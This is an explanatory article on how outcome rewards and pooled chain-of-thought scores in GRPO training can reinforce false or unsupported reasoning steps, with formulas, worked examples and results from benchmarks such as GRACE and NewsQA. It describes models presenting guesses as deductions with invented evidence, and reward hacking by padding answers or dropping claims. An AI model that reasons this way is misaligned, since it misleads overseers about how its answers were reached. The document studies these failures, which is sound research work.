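# Coarse-grained chain-of-thought evaluation and unfaithful reasoning in reinforcement learning

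## What is coarse-grained evaluation of a chain of thought?

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers train models to reason this way by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and an update makes the higher-scoring text more likely next time. Coarse-grained evaluation gives a whole chain of thought a single score. An outcome reward, the usual score in this kind of training, is even coarser because it depends only on the final answer. Either method can give a high score to a chain that contains a false step, and the update may then make that step more likely along with the rest of the text.

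Suppose a model is asked which of two magazines started first and is given a short note on each. One note says that Arthur's Magazine ran from 1844 to 1846, and the other describes First for Women. The model writes that Arthur's Magazine started in 1864 and First for Women in 1989, so Arthur's Magazine came first. A program that compares only final answers gives this response full marks because the answer is right, even though the first date is wrong by twenty years and the correct date was in the note.

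Each of those three sentences is a step, meaning one unit of a chain of thought. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) and *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) split the chain into sentences, while *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) prompts the model to number its steps. Other methods use units as small as single tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) or merge neighbouring steps, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The share of bad steps in a chain depends on how the chain is divided.

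### From a score to an update

A rollout is one complete attempt, including both the chain of thought and the answer. In online reinforcement learning, the current model generates the rollouts, so the next update is based on samples that reflect its current habits, including bad ones. Offline methods sample from the model's starting version.

Most of the experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper relative of an older algorithm, PPO. PPO trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well a piece of text is going at each token. GRPO drops that second model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares each one with the group's average:

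$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and $A_i$ is the advantage, the number of standard deviations by which $r_i$ is above or below the group's mean reward.

In a group of eight rollouts, where a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, two right answers give a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each right rollout then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With six right answers, these become about +0.58 and −1.73, so a right rollout gets a larger advantage when right answers are rarer in its group. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) points out, the group produces no update.

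The advantage then multiplies the update for each token in the rollout. According to *DRACO* (2026), a positive advantage makes the token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its probability unchanged. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, but those limits don't depend on whether a reasoning step is true.

Every token of a rollout normally receives the same advantage. If the magazine chain is one of two right answers in a group of eight, the false "1864" and the correct conclusion both get an advantage of +1.73. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem for rewards that depend only on the output. GRPO assigns credit between rollouts but not within them, so when a successful chain has a single good step in the middle, GRPO also reinforces the filler around it.

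Giving every token in a rollout the same advantage does limited harm on average. A step that tends to ruin answers will appear more often in failed rollouts than in successful ones, so over many samples, training discourages it more than it reinforces it. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that, as the group grows large, GRPO's uniform advantages give the same expected update direction as token-by-token credit, up to a scaling factor for each question. In practice groups are finite (Nie and colleagues sample eight initial rollouts per question, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64), so any one update remains noisy.

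But averaging recovers only how much a token changed the probability of a right answer. In the magazine example, any start date before 1989 leads to the same conclusion, so the error doesn't lower the reward, and in expectation outcome training doesn't correct it. A false step that makes the right answer more likely, such as a lucky guess stated as fact, gets positive credit on average. More samples remove the noise, but the credit still doesn't measure whether a step is true.

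### Three places where coarseness enters

Calling a method "coarse" or "step-level" conflates three design choices: what the judge looks at, how its judgements are combined, and which tokens receive the resulting signal. Several well-known methods are fine-grained in one of these and coarse in another.

| Method | What the judge looks at | How judgements combine | What the tokens receive |
|---|---|---|---|
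| GRPO with an outcome reward | The final answer | Nothing to combine | One advantage for the whole rollout |
| Reward of Pham and colleagues | Each step, plus the answer | Share of faithful steps, added to the answer score | One advantage for the whole rollout |
| FSPO, from Li and Ng | Each sentence, plus the answer | Average sentence score, added to the answer score | The rollout's advantage, with its sign reversed for some sentences |
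| FaithRL, from Nie and colleagues | Each sentence, plus the answer | No pooling when the answer is right | A separate reward for each sentence if the answer is right, one penalty for all if it is wrong |

The reward that Pham and colleagues use is the clearest case of step-level labels being reduced to a coarse training signal. A small model labels every step faithful or unfaithful, the training code turns the labels into a fraction, and GRPO spreads the result evenly over the rollout. They describe this as step-level feedback. That is accurate for the labels, but the update is not step-level because averaging discards which steps were unfaithful.

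Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) also averages sentence scores, but then uses the individual scores too. Its judge gives a sentence 1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. FSPO includes the average of those scores in the rollout's reward. Once GRPO has computed the advantage, FSPO reverses its sign for contradicted sentences in an above-average rollout and for entailed sentences in a below-average one. The false "1864" would get −1.73 where its neighbours got +1.73. Sentences that score 0 keep the rollout's advantage.

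FaithRL, by Nie and colleagues, avoids averaging but is still coarse-grained when the answer is wrong. Every token in the chain then gets the same penalty, including tokens in steps that the documents fully support.

A bad step can still be reinforced when each step has its own reward. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO with step rewards, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. If a false step has a normalised reward of −1 and is followed by three good steps at +0.5 each, the tokens in the false step get an advantage of +0.5. Later rewards are included because an early step affects what comes after it, but as a result the advantage partly reflects the quality of other steps. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) catalogues newer variants that split the response into segments and compute an advantage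 for each.

The older distinction between outcome and process reward models covers only the kind of judge and leaves the other two choices open. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared these two kinds of reward model, which are models trained to grade another model's work. An outcome-supervised reward model learns from whether the final answer was right, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from human labels on the steps. They found that the two kinds of feedback gave similar rates of wrong answers on school arithmetic problems, but that keeping the reasoning free of errors required either process feedback or a reward model that imitated it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, scaled the idea up with 800,000 human step labels. They used their PRM to choose among finished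 solutions and did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote them. To rank the solutions they needed one number for each, so they multiplied together the probabilities that each step was correct. One doubtful step lowers a product much more than it lowers an average, so the method of combining step scores matters even when the result is a single score.

### Correct, supported, and actually used

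The judge also needs a standard, and the literature has at least three that go by similar names.

A step is correct if what it states is true and its logic holds. Pham and colleagues define a step as context-faithful if every claim it introduces is directly supported by the documents the model was given or follows from them by valid deduction. Process faithfulness is the degree to which the written steps match the computation that produced the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes one type of process unfaithfulness, post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps rationalise an answer that was already fixed.

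The middle sentence of the magazine chain is correct, since First for Women did start in 1989, but it is not context-faithful, since neither note gives that date. We can't tell from the text whether it is process-faithful. The model may have recalled the date and compared it with the other one, or it may have settled on Arthur's Magazine as soon as it read "1844" and written the comparison afterwards. A chain can also be context-faithful without being process-faithful, if the model copies both dates accurately from its documents but the chain plays no part in its answer.

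This also happens in real chains. Pham and colleagues report one in which the model reached the right airport, Stockholm Arlanda, using a true statement about Swedish geography that appeared nowhere in its documents. The same separation occurs in whole chains as well as single steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that a chain can reach a right answer through a fictitious derivation, or be an accurate record of flawed reasoning.

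In training studies that supply documents, "unfaithful" nearly always means context-unfaithful. Li and Ng use the term "factuality", but their judge also tests each sentence against given evidence. Showing that the documents support a step does not show that the step influenced the answer, which requires separate tests. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that answer-only training can raise accuracy without increasing the chain's influence on the answer. The mathematical studies have no documents, and Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues both had people label steps for correctness. "Bad steps" may therefore refer to different failures in the mathematical and document-based studies.

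Liu and colleagues note that some process reward models (PRMs) learn whether a step is correct, while others learn its value, meaning the estimated chance that a chain continuing from that step will reach the right answer. A step can be correct without raising that chance, or false without lowering it. So although a value-based PRM scores individual steps, it judges them by whether they tend to lead to the right answer, which is the standard that outcome training already applies on average.

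Even studies of context faithfulness label the same sentence differently. Pham and colleagues would mark the 1989 sentence unfaithful because no document supports it. Li and Ng would label it neutral and score it 0, the same as "Wait" or "Aha". Nie and colleagues use a two-valued reward in training, so the sentence should get −1 if their judge catches it. They give looser instructions to a different judge, which grades final answers. Those instructions contain the same two magazine notes and an example of a fully supported answer, which adds that First for Women "was launched much later" even though the notes give no launch date for it.

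### The claim, and why it is two claims

The current wording of the claim comes from Nie and colleagues, who used it to motivate FaithRL in February 2026. They write that existing online reinforcement learning methods rely on outcome rewards or coarse-grained evaluation of the chain of thought, and that these "can inadvertently reinforce unfaithful reasoning when the final answer is correct". They study small reasoning models, with roughly 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, that answer questions from a supplied passage.

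In 2022, Uesato and colleagues cited work in which models optimised only for the final answer reached it through incorrect reasoning. Li and Ng suggested in 2025 that outcome rewards might explain why reasoning models hallucinate more. Nie and colleagues illustrate and directly test the part about outcome rewards by training models with GRPO on answer correctness alone and tracking what happens to the chains of thought.

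Nie and colleagues cite Li and Ng's method, FSPO, as an example of coarse evaluation, saying it gives "a coarse, global CoT score without penalizing unfaithful steps" (CoT is chain of thought). This is only partly fair. FSPO does average its sentence scores into one reward, but it also makes the advantage negative for contradicted sentences in a rollout that did well, which is a penalty on unfaithful steps by any ordinary reading. Nie and colleagues themselves credit FSPO with "fine-grained step-wise rewards" in their appendix. Their complaint does hold for sentences that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, such as the one about 1989, because these are rewarded or penalized along with the whole rollout. The reward used by Pham and colleagues is a clearer example of what Nie and colleagues object to, because it pools the step labels and then treats every token alike.

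The two claims also need different arguments. An outcome reward is the same whether the steps are true or false, so it does not directly discourage an unfaithful step that leaves the answer unchanged. A pooled score falls when a step is bad, and it reinforces that step only if the rest of the chain scores well enough, compared with the other rollouts in the group, to outweigh the loss. How often this happens depends on the length of the chain, the weight of the answer in the total, and the quality of the other rollouts. Evidence that answer-only training damages the reasoning therefore does not automatically apply to a reward that includes a score for the steps.

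## How can one score for a whole chain reward a false step?

The reward that Li and Ng use in FSPO shows how the rest of a chain can make up for a false step. For a chain of $N$ sentences it is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s_j$ is the score of sentence $j$ (+1 entailed, 0 neutral, −1 contradicted). The total runs from −1 to 2. Li and Ng added the average to give the model more feedback than a right-or-wrong answer provides. FSPO then reverses the advantage of some sentences, which the calculations below leave out.

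Suppose the evidence contradicts one sentence and entails all the others. The average is then $(N-2)/N$, which is 0.8 for a chain of ten sentences and 0.96 for a chain of fifty. Changing one sentence from entailed to contradicted lowers the reward by $2/N$, while a wrong answer lowers it by 1. So a wrong answer lowers the reward as much as five contradictions in the shorter chain and twenty-five in the longer one.

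The model can also reduce the penalty for a false step by writing more. If it adds ten entailed sentences to the ten-sentence chain, even ones that only restate the documents, the average rises from 0.8 to 0.9 with the error still in place. Something similar happens in practice with whole responses. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models on VeriScore, a graded reward based on how many of a response's claims retrieved web pages support. The models learned to add true but irrelevant statements, or to fall back on general ones that are trivially true.

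Pham and colleagues score each step 1 or 0, so a bad step lowers their reward by $1/N$, half as much as a contradiction lowers Li and Ng's. But Pham and colleagues also subtract $1/N$ for a step that is merely unsupported, which Li and Ng would usually score as neutral.

### Four rollouts for one question

The advantage depends on the other rollouts in the group, so dilution alone doesn't settle whether training reinforces the false step. Take an invented group of four rollouts, each with ten steps of equal length:

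- A has a right answer, nine entailed steps and one contradicted step.
- B has a right answer, four entailed steps and six neutral ones.
- C has a wrong answer and ten entailed steps.
- D has a wrong answer, five entailed steps and five contradicted ones.

Li and Ng's formula gives these rollouts rewards of 1.8, 1.4, 1.0 and 0, with a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.67. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from three other rewards. "Minimum" replaces the average step score with the lowest one. "All-or-nothing" gives 1 if the answer is right and no step is contradicted, and 0 otherwise.

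| Rollout | Answer only | Answer plus average | Answer plus minimum | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, one contradiction | +1.00 | +1.12 | −0.30 | −0.58 |
| B: right, six neutral steps | +1.00 | +0.52 | +0.90 | +1.73 |
| C: wrong, all steps entailed | −1.00 | −0.07 | +0.90 | −0.58 |
| D: wrong, five contradictions | −1.00 | −1.57 | −1.51 | −0.58 |

With the averaged reward, every token in A gets +1.12, so the false step and the nine sound steps around it all get the largest upward push in the group. This is slightly more than they would get from a reward that ignored the steps. B has no false steps but gets less than half as much, because one contradiction lowers the average by the same amount as two neutral sentences, and B has six. A and B would tie only if a contradiction scored −5 instead of −1.

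Pham and colleagues' scoring widens the gap because it counts B's six neutral steps as unfaithful. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, A gets about +1.36 and B about +0.39.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *FaithRL* that a single score for the whole rollout reinforces wrong steps that happen to lead to right answers and penalizes valid partial derivations. Their method shares only its name with that of Nie and colleagues. Rollout C is an example of the second problem, because an answer-only reward penalizes its ten supported steps as much as D's contradictions. The averaged reward barely penalizes C's supported steps, which is an advantage of pooling.

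Rewarding A also changes the other rollouts' advantages. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) describes this effect for answer-only rewards. Counting a right answer with flawed reasoning as a success shifts the group's mean and standard deviation, which distorts every advantage in the group. In the example, if A counted as a failure, B would be the only success and its advantage would be +1.73. Counting A as a success lowers B's advantage to +1.00 and increases the penalty on C and D from 0.58 to 1.00.

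### Other ways to combine step scores

A chain could instead be scored by its worst step rather than the average. In the example, this makes A's advantage negative, but all ten of A's steps get −0.30, including the nine that the evidence supports. C gets the same +0.90 as B, even though C's answer is wrong. The minimum is also the same for one contradiction as for five, so once a chain contains one bad step, avoiding a second doesn't improve its score.

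Using the lowest step score as the chain's score also penalizes chains that correct themselves. Pham and colleagues give an example using the principle that it is fraud to sell an item you know is defective while telling the buyer it is sound. A man sells a bicycle whose condition he knows little about, and its brakes turn out to be faulty. The model first writes that this fits the principle. In the next step it writes that the seller didn't know about the defect, and it then chooses the right answer. Because the first step is unfaithful, the chain gets the same low score as one that never corrects the mistake. Averaging the step scores would at least take the correction into account.

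Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, make the best case for the minimum, although their comparison is with a sum and their method doesn't treat all tokens alike. They trained models on mathematics with scores from a process reward model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones. In their version, each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. (The working version is a smoothed form of this rule.)

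The paper compares summing step rewards with taking their minimum on a nine-step rollout. In the first three steps, the model only thinks about the problem, and in the other six it tries to solve it but makes errors. Summing made the thinking steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely, so a model can earn reward by thinking about problems and never solving them. The minimum made every step less likely, especially the first incorrect one. In the paper's experiments, training with the sum collapsed almost at once.

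One problem with summing step scores is that the range of the total grows with the number of steps. In the four-rollout example, replacing the average with a sum would give rewards of 9, 5, 10 and 0, so C would get the highest reward despite its wrong answer. Averaging avoids this by keeping the combined step score between −1 and 1, but it dilutes the effect of each step.

A single doubtful step lowers the product of the steps' probabilities much more than it lowers their average. If nine steps each have a 99% chance of being correct and a tenth has a 10% chance, the average is 0.90 and the product is 0.09. But the product also falls as the chain gets longer. Fifty steps at 98% each have a product of only 0.36, although no single step looks doubtful.

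Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build a reward model around such a product. They define a "wrong state" as one from which the chain can no longer reach the right answer. For each step, the model estimates the chance of entering a wrong state, given that all earlier steps avoided one. Multiplying the chances of staying out of a wrong state gives the estimated probability that the chain ends in a right answer. When they train the model, they treat every chain with a right answer as having avoided wrong states, so the false "1864" in the magazine example would count as a good step. The product is sensitive to a single bad step only if that step hurts the chain's chance of reaching the right answer.

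All-or-nothing scoring works only if some chains pass, and few chains from small reasoning models do. Nie and colleagues had a larger model check every sentence that two small reasoning models wrote when answering questions about news articles. Only 6% of the chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 28% of those from Qwen3-1.7B had no unfaithful sentence.

If each of eight rollouts independently had the 6% chance of being clean, about 61% of groups would contain no clean chain. Every rollout in such a group gets a reward of 0, so the group produces no update. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) excludes these groups from its analysis. Their share is higher if some questions are harder than others, and requiring a right answer as well raises it further. Most of the remaining groups would have one clean chain, with an advantage of +2.65, and seven others with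 −0.38 each, whether they contained one unfaithful sentence or twenty.

The result depends heavily on which sentences are counted, since some of the flagged ones may have been transitions or asides. When Nie and colleagues kept only the sentences most relevant to the answer, 39% of the weaker model's chains were clean, meaning they had no flagged sentences. At that rate, only about 2% of groups would have no clean chain. An all-or-nothing reward could therefore still work if a method reliably identified the steps that matter.

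Chen and colleagues also show that sparse scoring can reduce factual errors. They scored a response 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between it and the retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. In long answers from Qwen3-8B, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for training on VeriScore. On short factual questions, where the model could say "I don't know", wrong answers fell to 27.6%, compared with 42.3% for VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) calls the all-or-nothing reward "sparse but robust" and uses both methods as baselines.

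One reason it worked may be that the models could easily pass by making fewer claims. In the biographies that Qwen3-8B wrote, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). The model mostly dropped claims it was likely to get wrong. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak, it wrote very short, uninformative answers. Chen and colleagues scored whole responses, and a chain of thought may be harder to trim this way because a later step may depend on the omitted one.

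### What many rollouts average out

The four-rollout example shows what can happen in one update. Over thousands of updates, chance effects from individual groups average out, so the harm lasts only if the false step tends to appear in rollouts that score well.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem about answer-only GRPO. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts with a sound chain of thought, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound chain reaches the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for a flawed chain. In a large group, the average advantages approach

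$$E[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{flawed}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If sound chains reach the right answer more often than flawed ones, training favours sound chains on average, even though the reward never looks at them.

For example, suppose half of the rollouts are sound, and that sound chains succeed 90% of the time and flawed ones 50%. Half of the flawed chains then get a positive advantage, which is what Nie and colleagues worry about. But the average advantage is still about −0.44 for a flawed chain and +0.44 for a sound one.

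The theorem assumes that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Nie and colleagues report some evidence for this. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 21% of the sentences were unfaithful in chains with right answers and 41% in chains with wrong ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 8% and 20%. But these figures come from comparing chains across different questions, while GRPO compares rollouts for the same question. A hard article could produce both more unfaithful sentences and more wrong answers without either causing the other. Testing the assumption would require comparing chains with right and wrong answers to the same question.

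When the two chances are equal, the average push is zero, so training neither spreads nor removes a false step that doesn't affect the answer, like the "1864" in the magazine example.

The same thing happens when a question becomes easy. If sound and flawed chains both always reach the right answer, every advantage is zero and the flawed chains stay as common as they were. This may help explain a result from Wen and colleagues' training run on mathematics. After 180 steps, the model almost always answered most of the easier training questions correctly, yet a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

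### When a false step pays

The same algebra applies to properties of a chain other than soundness. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" and "flawed" with "long" and "short" to explain why chains grow during training. They argue that training favours length if long chains reach right answers more often. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about the unnecessary text that a model writes after reaching the right answer. GRPO reinforces this text if continuing tends to coincide with a positive advantage. Training likewise keeps reinforcing a false step if chains that contain it are right more often than chains that don't.

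A single score is most likely to reward a false step when the model remembers or guesses an answer and then invents evidence to justify it. Suppose that in half of the rollouts the model works through a long set of documents, sometimes loses track, and is right 60% of the time. In the other half it recalls the answer from its earlier training, makes up a supporting detail, and is right 80% of the time. An answer-only reward gives the rollouts with made-up details an average advantage of about +0.22, and the rollouts that work through the documents about −0.22. Wen and colleagues allow for such cases, writing that a model's existing biases may lead to right answers through spurious correlations and that training may then reinforce those biases.

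The percentages here are made up, but models do write steps of this kind. In one example that Pham and colleagues collected, the model writes that its references don't include where the film director Mario Bava died. It then concludes that he died in Rome, because the film is Italian and the only Polish embassy mentioned in the references is there. If guesses like this one are often correct on the training questions, training on answers alone will make the model guess more and present its guesses as deductions.

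### How far a pooled score corrects this

A pooled score changes the calculation because a false step now costs something in every rollout, whatever the answer. In Li and Ng's reward, assuming that the other sentences score the same, a contradicted sentence in place of an entailed one changes the expected reward by

$$\Delta - \frac{2}{N}$$

where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the false version raises the chance of a right answer. If the step has nothing to do with the answer, $\Delta$ is zero and the pooled reward pushes against the false version on average. If $\Delta$ is larger than $2/N$, the false version still wins.

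In the example of the invented justification, $\Delta$ is 0.2. The penalty for one contradicted sentence in a chain of ten is exactly 0.2, so the two habits tie. In a chain of fifty, the penalty is only 0.04, so the pooled reward is higher with the invention. If the judge marks the invented detail as neutral because the documents don't mention it, the penalty halves. This threshold is derived from the reward formula, not measured, but it suggests that pooling is least effective for long chains and for false steps that do the most to secure the answer.

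This makes the four-rollout example look less alarming. If A's one false step had been true, A's reward would have been 2.0 and its advantage about +1.24 instead of +1.12. Both versions of the sentence are reinforced, but only one can fill that place in the text, so their probabilities can't both rise indefinitely. If the model samples the two versions equally often, the true one becomes more likely relative to the false one. The difference between their advantages is about 0.12, roughly a tenth of the advantage that A's false step received.

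Noise in the reward can easily hide a difference that small. If the model is right half the time, the answer part of the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. For a difference of 0.2 to equal its standard error, training needs roughly 13 rollouts with the false step and 13 without it. A difference of 0.04, the penalty in a fifty-sentence chain, needs about 310 of each. Li and Ng sample eight rollouts per question. Small penalties can still add up if the same habit, such as inventing dates, appears in thousands of questions, but a false claim about one magazine may never appear often enough for that to happen. The judge's mistakes add to the noise, since one wrongly flagged sentence changes the score as much as a real contradiction.

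The penalty isn't always small, however, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, three chains are fully entailed and the fourth has one contradiction. All the variation in reward then comes from that one step, so the flawed chain gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each, whether the chains have ten sentences or fifty. Dilution therefore weakens the signal mainly when a group contains both right and wrong answers. On questions that the model always gets right, a pooled score can penalize a false step heavily, but it penalizes a valid step just as heavily if the judge flags it by mistake.

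An answer-only reward doesn't depend on the steps, so it gives no signal in that last group. A pooled score often gives a weak signal, but the signal has the right sign unless the false step adds more to the score by helping the answer than it takes away by being false. This fits the one direct comparison by Pham and colleagues, in which models trained with the pooled reward wrote a larger share of faithful steps than models trained on answers alone, at all three sizes tested.

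## How often do right answers rest on unsupported steps?

Training can reinforce a bad step only if its chain scores well, so the size of the problem depends on how often right answers and bad steps occur together. Pham and colleagues built GRACE, a benchmark released in June 2026, to measure this with human labels.

Ten models were given questions with reference documents and told to reason in numbered steps, cite the documents and add nothing from outside. Eight have open weights and 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the other two are GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The questions came from four datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require a model to connect facts from several Wikipedia passages, while ReClor and LogiQA contain logic problems from graduate admission tests and Chinese civil service exams. The models wrote about 160,000 reasoning chains with more than 640,000 steps in total.

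Three language models then judged whether each step was faithful, and all three agreed on 79.2% of the steps. To make the test set hard, Pham and colleagues chose chains on which the judges disagreed, balancing the selection across the ten models. Two pairs of annotators labelled separate parts of this set, and a fifth person settled disagreements within each pair. The test set has 437 chains and 2,044 steps. The annotators' agreement on faithfulness, corrected for chance, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

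The error categories came from the models' mistakes. A language model wrote free-form descriptions of what was wrong with about 30,000 steps, and a clustering program sorted most of these descriptions into 138 groups. The researchers then merged the groups into eight categories. They got the same eight when they repeated the process with a different model describing the errors.

| Category | Type of error | Example from GRACE |
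|---|---|---|
| Reversed reasoning | A condition or cause turned around | "A group must unite to have influence" becomes "inability to unite is necessary" |
| Wrong argument reading | A mistake about what the passage argues | Napoleon becomes a member of the alliance that fought him |
| Rule violation | A breach of a stated condition | Berto goes to Canada, which the passage rules out |
| Overreaching claim | A conclusion stronger than the premises | "Almost all advances" becomes "every advance" |
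| Groundedness violation | A claim that no document supports | Mario Bava died in Rome because his film is Italian |
| Contradiction | A conflict with an explicit statement | The Russians won at Borodino, where the passage has the French winning |
| Confusion | A fact attached to the wrong thing | Finland gets the Dutch word for a type of college |
| Evidence neglect | A failure to find information that is there | The Circus Maximus has no building date, although a document gives one |

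The first four categories apply to the logic problems and the last four to the Wikipedia questions. Groundedness violations made up 46.2% of the errors on the Wikipedia questions, so many of the "unfaithful" steps there may be true statements that the documents don't contain.

Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The share of right answers that contain an unfaithful step is a different figure, which also depends on how often clean chains (those with no unfaithful steps) are right. Suppose 70 of 100 chains have an unfaithful step and 35 of those 70 are right. If 28 of the 30 clean chains are also right, 35 of the 63 right answers (56%) contain an unfaithful step. If only 15 of the clean chains are right, the share is 70%. Pham and colleagues give no accuracy for clean chains, so we can't calculate this share from their figure, or how much an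 unfaithful step lowers accuracy.

The 49.5% also comes from chains that Pham and colleagues picked because they were hard to judge. This selection left out many chains in which every step was clearly supported, and many with an error so obvious that all three judges caught it. Obvious errors probably lead to wrong answers more often than borderline ones do, so the figure for ordinary chains could well be lower. It would also depend on the model. In the test set, the share of unfaithful steps ranged from 16.1% for Gemma-4-31B to 58.1% for GPT-4o-mini, and even the best of these models is well behind the current frontier.

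### An outside fact and a corrected mistake

Pham and colleagues describe two chains that reached right answers despite a bad step. In the first, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered "Stockholm Arlanda" when asked for the main international airport in the home city of Daniel Majstorović's team. According to the documents, he began his career at IF Brommapojkarna, but they don't give the club's location. The model filled the gap from memory, stating that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. The chain also included the fact that Malmö FF is from Malmö, which the answer didn't need.

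The annotators marked that step unfaithful and the next two faithful, although the last one repeats that the club is from Stockholm. So the label marks where the outside fact enters the chain, and later steps that depend on it can still pass. The unfaithful label is also debatable, because the model could arguably have inferred the city from the documents alone. One document mentions a coach who left Brommapojkarna for its "Stockholm rival" Hammarby, which suggests that both clubs are from Stockholm.

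The second chain is the one about the faulty bicycle, in which Qwen3-8B corrected its own misreading before it answered. (The question asks for the flaw in an argument, a type that Pham and colleagues had meant to filter out of the logic datasets.)

Here the right answer rests on the correction, and the false step contributed nothing to it. Whether that step should still count as a fault depends on what the label is for. The labelling instructions in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) count a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) also labels the original mistake as wrong, but it counts the step that fixes it as right, whereas earlier methods treated everything after the first error as wrong. Yang and colleagues found that three existing process reward models often rejected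 right solutions that contained a corrected error. The best of the three accepted 98% of error-free solutions and 88% of corrected ones, and the worst accepted 79% and 27%.

Labelling the original step as false seems right, since it was false when the model wrote it. The label causes a problem only when the chain is graded with a score such as the minimum over steps, because that one step then gives the whole chain a low score.

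The choice greatly affects the count. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted any false claim as an error, even if the model later repaired it, but they didn't count plausible claims that only lacked support. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. Eight of those errors were made while exploring an approach or were repaired before the conclusion. Seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't change the requested conclusion.

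In the remaining two solutions, about 1% of the right answers, the argument for the answer failed. One question was about the effect of a mute on a violin's bridge and asked whether the last of three quantities goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude of the vibration decreases. The last quantity was actually the resonance frequency, which also goes down.

16% of right answers contained a false step, and about 1% depended on one. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the people and models assigning the labels could see the reference answers, which may have made them more likely to miss subtle errors in successful solutions. The 1% can't be assumed to apply to models that answer from a supplied text, because physics solutions have no such text to be faithful to.

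### Small reasoning models on news articles

Nie and colleagues tried to separate important steps from unimportant ones in a setting with documents. The table shows their results for the two untrained models on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles. Qwen3-32B judged each sentence.

| Measurement on NewsQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers faithful to the article | 67.40% | 92.00% |
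| Chains with no unfaithful sentence | 6.00% | 28.35% |
| Chains with none on the key reasoning path | 39.11% | 52.93% |
| Unfaithful sentences, right answers | 21.03% | 8.26% |
| Unfaithful sentences, wrong answers | 40.64% | 19.72% |
| Same, key path only, right answers | 19.28% | 6.96% |
| Same, key path only, wrong answers | 35.75% | 18.77% |

The 6% figure makes the chains look worse than they are, because one flagged sentence is enough to fail a chain. If each sentence had an independent 21% chance of being flagged, only 6% of twelve-sentence chains would have no flags. The judge also received each sentence without the question or the earlier sentences, so it may have flagged some only because it couldn't resolve references such as "he" or "the second one".

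The key reasoning path is meant to be the line of sentences that leads to the answer. Nie and colleagues find it by removing sentences and measuring perplexity, which is how unexpected a piece of text is to a model. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of each token given everything before it. If every token of the answer has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If the probability drops to one tenth, it rises to 10.

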